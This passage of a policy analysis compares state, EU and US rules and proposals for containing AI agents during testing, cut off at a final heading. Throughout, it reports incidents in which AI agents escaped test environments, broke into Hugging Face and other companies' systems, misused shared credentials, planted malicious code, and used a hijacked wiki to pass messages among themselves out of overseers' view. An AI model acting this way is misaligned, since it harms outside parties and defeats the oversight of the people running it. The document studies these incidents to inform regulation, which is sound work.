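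New York and Illinois set much shorter deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a similar reasonable-belief test. Both states keep California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

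Reasonable belief is a better starting point for a reporting deadline than California's "discovering", because a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off a conclusion. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the package store to get into other systems. If the definition of a reportable incident had covered such events, New York's 72-hour deadline could have started running then, more than a week before the restart of 7 July. Under the present definition, a shorter deadline only speeds up reports about injuries and catastrophes.

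New York has a way to widen the duty without a new law. The office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will enforce the RAISE Act can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require reports of escapes from test environments, although a developer might argue that such a rule exceeds the statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so the regulator would have firmer grounds to object to a vague sentence about isolation.

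Illinois goes further by requiring independent yearly audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The audits and the framework duty do not start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor can see unredacted documents, and the audit report must explain any material departure from the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

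An auditor can ask for proof that the company keeps any promises about test environments in its framework, but has little to examine if there are none. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to have both audit experience and technical knowledge of frontier models.

The table applies the eight questions to SB 53 and notes where the other two laws differ.

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
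|---|---|---|
| Does it apply before release and inside the company? | Yes. The framework must address internal use, and the reporting duty covers unreleased models. | The same. |
| Must someone check the isolation before a run? | No, unless the developer's framework promises it. | The same, but in Illinois an auditor must check compliance from 2028. |
| Does it restrict outbound access? | No, unless the framework does. | The same. |
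| Must the tester state the permitted targets? | No, unless the framework promises it. | The same. |
| Does it require live monitoring and a way to stop a run? | No. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. | The same, but New York requires more detail. |
| Is it stricter with reduced safeguards? | No. | No. |
| Does it divide duties between developer and evaluator? | No. The duties fall on the developer. | No. |
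| Must someone report failures to an authority and to those harmed? | To an authority, within 15 days, for four narrow categories. Not to those harmed. | To an authority, within 72 hours, for the same categories. Not to those harmed. |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so a public lawsuit by an attorney general would probably matter more than the fine.

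### Computer crime law

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would normally be a criminal matter. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried it out on purpose. He said that would likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking.

OpenAI's case differs because nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target, and the main offences under the Act require a person to knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission. A prosecutor could point out that staff had known since late June that agents were breaking into other systems. But those systems were inside OpenAI's own research environment, and running a test carelessly is different from intending a break-in.

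A civil negligence claim would not require proof of intent, and SB 53 does not affect such claims. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and that OpenAI's breach of that duty caused its losses. California's data breach law requires the company that was hacked to notify those affected. Hugging Face might therefore have had to tell its own users about the intrusion, but OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, had no equivalent duty under that law.

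## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act goes further than California's SB 53 because its code of practice lists cyberattacks among the incidents that developers must report, even if they cause no deaths or injuries. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests. Its duties depend on a model reaching the EU market, and OpenAI never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

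### The four duties in Article 55

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider, wherever the company is based.

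Article 55 gives these providers four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.
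- They must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of the four mentions the environment in which tests run. The duty to reduce risks extends to development, so it is broad enough to include that environment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers must address, and the July breach involved both.

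### What signing the code changes

Article 55 is short, so the Commission had independent experts draft the more detailed code of practice. Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, reproduces the final text of July 2025 on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, in *Code of Practice*). The code's safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters expected there to be between five and 15 such companies.

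Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, but its text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them. Meta, whose model also entered another company's systems, therefore has to report serious incidents without undue delay, but has not committed to the code's specific deadlines.

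Formal technical standards could eventually replace the code as the main guide. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission wants to try out the code first, which could delay standards until at least 2030.

### How signatories must test their models

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. During development, they may run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training. In the full tests, they must bring out as much of the model's ability as a capable attacker could, for example by adding tools or computing time. Where appropriate, they must also give testers the version with the fewest safeguards.

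The code therefore asks for conditions much like those in which agents escaped in 2026. Signatories must also consider the risks to "model security" from this wider access and take appropriate security measures for the evaluations. A regulator could read the requirement for security measures as including containment, but the stated concern is the security of the model.

Test results must also be valid and reproducible. One way to show this is to document the test environment and how it differs from the real world. This documentation would have to state whether the environment had internet access, but a developer could report an open connection without closing it.

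An outside evaluator must also test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluator must be financially independent of the developer, which may be hard to show for a company whose income comes from developers' fees. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, from design to analysis. Irregular usually delivers in two or three days. An evaluator that reuses existing simulations spends less time on design but needs time to check that the environment is still closed.

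One rule meant to protect the evaluator's independence could hinder containment. A developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. This makes sense for the results, since a developer could otherwise train its model on the test, but it also means the developer needs permission before it can monitor the runs for signs of an escape. The contract between them should grant that permission for safety monitoring only.

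### What the security measures protect

The security commitment mainly concerns theft of the model's weights. Signatories must protect their models and physical infrastructure against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". They must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and control physical access to data centres.

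The code treats the model itself as a possible attacker. Its definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models, and signatories must protect against sabotage and against a model copying out its own weights. To prevent such copying, the code recommends "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". This is its only mention of isolating code that a model runs, and the purpose is to stop the weights from getting out.

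A sandbox built to stop a model from taking its own weights may also protect outsiders, but it does not have to. The weights usually sit outside the sandbox, and an agent can attack a stranger's server without moving them. A company that uses a different measure from the one listed only has to show that its measure achieves the same objective.

Several general measures would still have helped OpenAI. Signatories must restrict account sharing, and OpenAI's agents misused a shared credential for weeks. Signatories must also install intrusion detection tools on all networks and devices, and have a team that responds to alerts in a timely and effective way. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, but its team let the run continue. The code does not specify whether a run must stop while staff investigate.

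The commitment also exempts models from these measures if they are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable for preventing theft, since a thief would gain little, but it makes less sense for containing agents, because ASD found that a good harness can bring mid-range models close to the best ones.

The duty to keep systemic risks acceptable is a better basis for requiring containment. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control, which the code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code's listed sources of risk include access to tools, weak infrastructure security and a tendency to collude with other AI models, all of which played a part in July. The AI Office could argue that a company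 cannot call the risk acceptable if its test environment has only one barrier. However, the company makes the first judgement, and the code's examples of safety measures, such as filters and refusal training, do not include a secure test environment.

### Which incidents a provider must report

Under the code, the deadline for a first report depends on what happened. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

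| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report a serious incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

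The Act defines a serious incident more narrowly than the code does. Its definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list cybersecurity breaches. The better reading is that a serious cybersecurity breach is still reportable by itself, because otherwise the separate deadline for reporting one would have little purpose. But the code gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two texts differ, so a company could argue that it has to report a cyberattack only if the attack also caused one of the harms in the Act.

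The Act's definition also refers to an AI system, whereas Article 55 concerns models. This is a smaller difficulty for agents, which, according to the European Commission, typically contain a general-purpose model and usually count as AI systems.

### The 2026 cases under these categories

Leaving aside whether the Act covers an unreleased model, the breach of Hugging Face fits the five-day category well because it was a cyberattack on another company's servers. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. They add that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office.

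It is arguable whether OpenAI had to report the earlier events inside the company. The code does not limit a cybersecurity breach to other people's systems. On 27 June staff knew that agents were using the package store to get into other systems, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken control of it. A report was due by 2 July if the first event was a serious breach, or by 10 July if only the second was. Both deadlines fell before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that nobody outside had suffered any harm and that the damage was easy to repair.

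If they were not serious incidents, they were probably near misses, which the code defines as situations where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A near miss alone does not require a report, but a company must review its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. That review could have given OpenAI a reason to re-examine the package store before the restart on 7 July, though the code sets no deadline for the review and does not require the company to stop testing until it is finished.

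Anthropic's cases vary more in severity. Mythos 5's malicious package and its break-in to a company's database were a cyberattack in any ordinary sense. The January incident was less clearly serious, since it affected one machine and one person's information. If EU data protection law covered that person, the 15-day category might apply instead. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by 24 July, so if they were serious breaches, a report would have been due by 29 July. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI informed EU officials about their cases.

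Mythos 5's failed attack on a software project in AISI's test looks like a near miss. Signatories of the code give the AI Office a report on their model's risks, and Anthropic could still have to update its report if the attempt seriously undermined its reasons for calling those risks acceptable.

Two other OpenAI cases show how uncertain the threshold is. The company's agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, yet OpenAI filed an incident report. The Commission had received it by 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident, but a spokesperson would not say when it arrived. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about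 the incident weeks before they disclosed it.

By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, named after a package service for the programming language Ruby. The Commission confirmed this to the news site Euractiv and said it knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A numerical threshold would help, for example one based on how many outside systems an agent entered. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into someone else's system, whatever the damage, would also help.

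Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the German case. The code's deadlines start only when the provider knows its model was involved, so they do not speed up detection. The code also does not require providers to warn people whose systems their agents have entered.

### Models that never reach the market

Everything above assumes that the Act applies to the model. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) considers this exclusion alongside the Act's definitions of a provider and of market placement, and concludes that a model still in internal testing may fall entirely outside the duties on evaluation, security and incidents, even if it is dangerous. The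 analysis attributes this gap to the Act having been designed for finished models.

There are three arguments for a wider reading:

- The preamble expects providers to report serious incidents that a model's development causes, as well as those caused by its use. It also states that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. But a preamble only helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles.
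- The code commits signatories to manage risks over a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. This clearly helps with a model that later goes on sale. It is less helpful for one that never does.
- A prototype may count as a version of a model already on the market. The code treats versions with different tools or safeguards as the same model, and Commission guidelines from 2025 do the same for everything a provider builds on one large initial training run. If OpenAI's prototype shared that run with a released model, the duties could reach it.

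The third argument is the strongest, because it relies on OpenAI's existing position as a provider and does not stretch the meaning of "market". It depends on technical facts about how OpenAI built the prototype, and the AI Office can ask for that information.

A European Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, saying that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing and that its drafters never foresaw escapes of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both statements.

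Scannell's argument is more convincing on this point. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission's reading would also start the duties only when the agent escapes, so the AI Office could not require a developer to check the isolation beforehand, and a careless test that happened to harm nobody would remain outside the law.

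An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused Anthropic's January incident. Claude Opus 4.6 was on the market by the time Anthropic discovered the incident in August, so the company had a clearer duty to report it. Anthropic's internal research model, however, raises the same question as OpenAI's prototype.

### Outside evaluators and the eight questions

Article 55 binds providers, so neither a company such as Irregular nor a public body such as AISI has duties under it when evaluating a model that another company built. The code affects evaluators only through the developers that hire them. To qualify under the code, an evaluator must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols" and must agree to protect any confidential information it receives. A developer could insist that these protocols cover containment, but an evaluator could meet the requirement as written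 by protecting its client's secrets well.

If a test at an evaluator goes wrong, the developer has to report it. The code requires developers to make it easier for third parties to report incidents to them or to the authorities, but it does not require the evaluator to report anything. A developer may therefore learn late, or never, about a fault that the evaluator has already found in another client's tests.

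| Question | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|
| Do they apply before release and inside the company? | Partly. They cover the development of models that reach the EU market. Lawyers dispute whether they cover others. |
| Must someone check the isolation before a run? | No. Signatories must have their security tested, but not before each run. |
| Do they restrict outbound access? | No. The recommended sandboxes are meant to keep the model's weights in. |
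| Must the tester state the permitted targets? | No. |
| Do they require live monitoring and a way to stop a run? | Partly. Signatories need intrusion detection and a response team, but no rule on ending a run. |
| Are they stricter with reduced safeguards? | Partly. The extra measures mainly protect the model. |
| Do they divide duties between developer and evaluator? | Partly. The developer must choose an evaluator with suitable security, and keeps all the legal duties. |
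| Must someone report failures to an authority and to those harmed? | To the AI Office, within two to 15 days under the code. Not to those harmed. |

### The AI Office's powers and its response

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach. The AI Office can now demand documents, access models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). For OpenAI, 3 per cent of turnover would be far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The AI Office can also fine a company for refusing to answer or giving misleading answers, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

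The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 remained in force, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

The AI Office may need wider access than companies are used to giving. Draft enforcement rules, on which the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented in April, would let evaluators working for the Commission examine model weights, hosting infrastructure and the state of a running system. Access to infrastructure matters most for containment, because an inspector who can only send questions to a model cannot find out whether its sandbox has a route to the internet.

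Such inspections need skilled staff. The unit that enforces these rules had 36 people at the end of July, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38. The drafters of the code had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone.

By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In late August it used its new powers for the first time, sending leading developers requests for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily,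 which the AI Office considered insufficient.

On 9 October the AI Office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control. The experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. The same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her assessment is hard to reconcile with her officials' statement that they will not enforce the Act during testing.

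The requests for information may achieve more than the Commission's legal theory. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the AI Office can ask them this without first settling whether the Act covers a prototype. A company could still refuse to discuss unreleased models and challenge a fine in court. By mid-October the Commission had announced no finding against either company.

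## Proposals for binding requirements on AI testing

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act by itself requires anyone to check that a test environment is closed before an agent runs in it. Companies, lawmakers and governments proposed stricter rules in 2026, in some cases before the public knew of any escape. Most of the proposals would add duties to monitor models, shut them down or report incidents, and few would bind the outside evaluators that run tests for developers.

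### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin. A LinkedIn post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, is the closest thing to a legal text. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that might get past a third party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from getting around internal controls.

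These duties would apply directly to training and tests, which SB 53 now covers mainly through the promises a developer makes in its framework. The breach of Hugging Face fits OpenAI's definition well, but the definition is narrow because the conduct must threaten both security controls "and" confidential information. It does not clearly cover OpenAI's agents, which filled a German wiki with posts but stole nothing, or Mythos 5, which tried to plant malicious code in a public project during AISI's test. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover more such cases.

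The quoted wording also does not require a company to stop a run or report what its monitoring finds. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring worked, but staff let the run continue. The cybersecurity duty concerns models that get around controls, which leaves out Anthropic's models because they went online through connections that nobody had closed. A duty to keep agents inside the test environment, however they might get out, would cover both companies' cases.

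OpenAI (2025) had been more cautious a year earlier, when it urged California not to duplicate other democratic governments' requirements and pointed to the EU's code of practice. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a suspicion about the change of mind. The technology executive Darren Kimura said that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules, but their competitors may not be able to. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By then it had already extended its monitoring to training and evaluation, so the amendment would mostly make rivals spend what OpenAI had spent.

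This justifies reading the wording closely, but it is a weak reason to reject the proposal. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the legislature could use the same limit here. The burden would then fall on Google, Meta and Anthropic, not on start-ups. The amendment would also stop OpenAI from quietly dropping its own monitoring later. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session ended for the year, leaving little time to act on it.

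### Carnegie's advice on the existing law

California can also do more with its existing law. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, published on 10 November, is meant to guide the state's early choices, including how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Both choices matter for test environments. A detailed framework gives the Attorney General more to enforce, and officials who sort reports well could handle a lower reporting threshold without being overwhelmed by trivial incidents.

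The report's advice is not binding, but it may well be influential. One member of its writing group has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. So few people know this field well that the same experts advise the state and work for the companies it oversees. This creates a risk of regulatory capture even when no company drafts the rules.

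### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a federal bill on 23 July and cited the breach of Hugging Face as an example of the danger. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

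The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would bind companies that offer a powerful AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies would have to be able to stop a system's output, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security.

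After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company under an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records so that people can learn from failures (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*).

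The bill's list of incidents is in some ways broader than SB 53's. It sets the threshold for harm at ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and three of its four categories require no harm at all:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

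However, every category excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the breach of Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, because it happened during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which arguably rules out an agent running commands on a third party's servers. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a company could rely on that phrase even after an agent escapes its test environment.

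The exclusion would cover testing but not training. The incident in May, when agents in training used OpenAI's package store to reach the internet, could therefore have counted as a reportable loss of control, while the July attack might have been exempt even though it was far more serious.

An exemption for tests is sensible because a developer that must report every alarming result, and risks a shutdown order each time, has a reason to run fewer tests that might produce one. Congress could protect testing with a narrower exemption that covers only what happens inside the test environment. Developers would then have to report a model that reaches an outside system during a test, but not one that deceives its testers in a closed sandbox.

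The duty to maintain a means of shutdown has no such exemption. If that duty covered OpenAI's research prototype, the company would have needed a reliable way to stop every copy, which it lacked in late July. Evaluators such as Irregular would have no duties unless they sold a powerful AI system of their own.

### A separate bill on incident reports

Moran had already drafted a bill that suits the 2026 incidents better. The 23 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report an event to the Secretary of Commerce, starting when they know or reasonably believe that it has happened. The secretary would decide which models and developers the law covers, based on thresholds such as a model's abilities.

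Under the bill, reportable events would include a model trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the package store to get into other systems. If the bill had been in force, a report would have been due by 4 July, three days before the tests restarted. The bill would give the department no express power to halt a test, but someone outside OpenAI would have known about the problem and could have asked questions.

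This bill also exempts some tests, on stricter conditions. The behaviour must come solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model must not be in public use, and the behaviour must not indicate what the model would do once deployed. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit break-ins, and that its models behaved far better with the instructions from its coding product. But it obtained the latter result only in August, so it would have had little evidence for an exemption in early July.

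The bill also covers near-misses, which are events that only luck or a third party's conduct kept from posing a serious risk. In AISI's test, a software maintainer rejected malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted. Anthropic's safeguards played no part in that rejection, so Anthropic might have had to report the attempt even though AISI was running the test.

Companies may fear that a report will become evidence against them, so the bill would bar the use of reports in lawsuits and most enforcement proceedings. Officials could still use them to respond to a danger or to impose penalties of up to $2 million a day on a developer that breaks the reporting rules. The protection should encourage early and frank reports, but an agency that learned of a careless test from a report would have to prove the carelessness from other evidence. So would a company whose systems an agent had entered, and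 the bill would not require the developer to tell that company anything.

Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

### Amodei's outline and evaluators inside companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlines legislation that would go well beyond reporting (Amodei, 2026). The outline, which he describes as early, has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors, and a slower pace of development overall. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

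The evaluators inside companies matter most for test environments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how they could work. They would have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. GovAI recommends that they examine at least how a company monitors its agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and how well the models are aligned. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

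Such an evaluator at OpenAI in June could have asked why so many agents shared one credential and who would decide on a restart. METR and Redwood Research became involved only after the incident and did not examine the company's safeguards. An evaluator inside Anthropic might still have missed the open connections at Irregular, because that network belonged to a contractor. Any law giving evaluators a right of access would need to cover outside test environments too.

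Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The proposed legislation, however, had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had already mentioned this accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

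Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related objection to the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow down. This objection, about who should write and enforce the rules, is stronger against voluntary promises than against a statute, because a legislature can take a company's idea and change the parts that suit the company.

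### Licences for evaluators

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June before the company discovered its own incidents, is a fuller proposal that would impose a security duty on evaluators themselves. Anyone with privileged access to a model, such as to a version with reduced safeguards, would need protections that match the sensitivity of that access. The framework addresses reduced safeguards and outside evaluators more directly than the other main proposals do. But its security chapter mainly concerns model theft, so a legislature would have to add explicit containment requirements.

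The framework also suggests that governments set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and rate their work. Highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random, to stop developers from choosing the least demanding ones. The framework's only example of a rating criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, so an evaluator with an open network could still score well. Licensing would do more for containment if it required evaluators to show that their test environments can withstand an attack by a capable agent, and to warn all their customers when they find a fault.

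Licensing could also drive out small evaluators, which already struggle to afford secure environments. The framework would offset some of the cost with public or pooled funding, which would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies whose systems they test.

None of these proposals would rate sandboxes separately. A rating could help buyers, but it would quickly go out of date, since OpenAI's strongest models have escaped from hardened virtual machines. It would have to name the model that tried to escape the sandbox and expire when a more capable model became available.

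The framework's definition of a critical safety incident shows why a company's proposal needs independent scrutiny. The definition largely follows SB 53, but it includes thefts of model weights even when no one is hurt. It would probably still have excluded all four of Anthropic's own incidents.

In *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, Congressman Liccardo proposes rewarding companies whose models meet the best safety practices. His planned bill would have the Commerce Department's AI centre define those practices for each category of risk and identify the models that meet them. Companies would gain protection from liability under state law in each category where their models qualify. The centre would raise its requirements as practices improved, which Liccardo considers better suited to a fast-moving technology than a fixed standard.

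This would not fit test environments well, because the centre would approve models, while the fault in a test often lies in the network around the model. The protection could also prevent a company in Hugging Face's position from suing for negligence. Under Anthropic's framework, compliance would not confer immunity, which is better for outsiders because they have few other remedies.

### The British plan and the Paris Call

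On 22 September the UK prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI followed on 12 October with a plan to work out best practice with developers, which could later inform formal technical standards. The institute argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so its work could cover training as well as tests.

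AISI has rebuilt a test environment after its own incident, so it should know which controls are practical. But the plan creates no duties. A careless tester would face consequences only if the advice became a standard and a law or contract then referred to that standard.

The Paris Call, which the Élysée (2026) published on 9 November, is a political declaration. It states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it. They promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts to one another about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) says that President Macron had reported support for independent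 public assessments in October, which sounds firmer than the Call's wording on testing.

The French safety group CeSIA complains that the Call has no means of enforcement. It sets no deadlines, and neither Google nor Meta signed it, although models from both companies entered outside systems during tests at Irregular. Shared alerts would still be useful in that situation. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July. An alert to other developers that day, naming the evaluator and describing the fault, could have prompted all of Irregular's customers to search their past tests. To make such alerts dependable, the signatories would have to agree which incidents to report and how quickly.

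The table lists each proposal's contribution to the eight questions and its status in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | Frontier developers | Monitoring during training and tests; stronger internal security | A request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million from a powerful AI system | A means of shutdown; reports to an authority, except for events in tests | A bill in the House |
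| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Reports to an authority within seven days, including many events in tests | A bill in the House |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Outside checks before release and inside the company | An early outline; Anthropic follows parts of it voluntarily |
| Anthropic's framework | Large developers, and evaluators with privileged access | Security duties for evaluators, linked to reduced safeguards | A company's proposal |
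| Liccardo's bill | Nobody; companies could choose to take part | Depends on the practices the centre defines | Announced |
| Carnegie's advice | Nobody | More detailed frameworks and better use of incident reports | Published |
| UK best-practice plan | Nobody | Possible standards for secure development | Work has begun |
| Paris Call | Its signatories, but not legally | Shared alerts, shutdown mechanisms and some outside testing | Signed |

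Neither federal bill would require testers to check that the test environment is isolated before a run or to list the permitted targets. OpenAI's request and Anthropic's framework mention neither requirement.

### Fixed controls, proof of containment or incident reports

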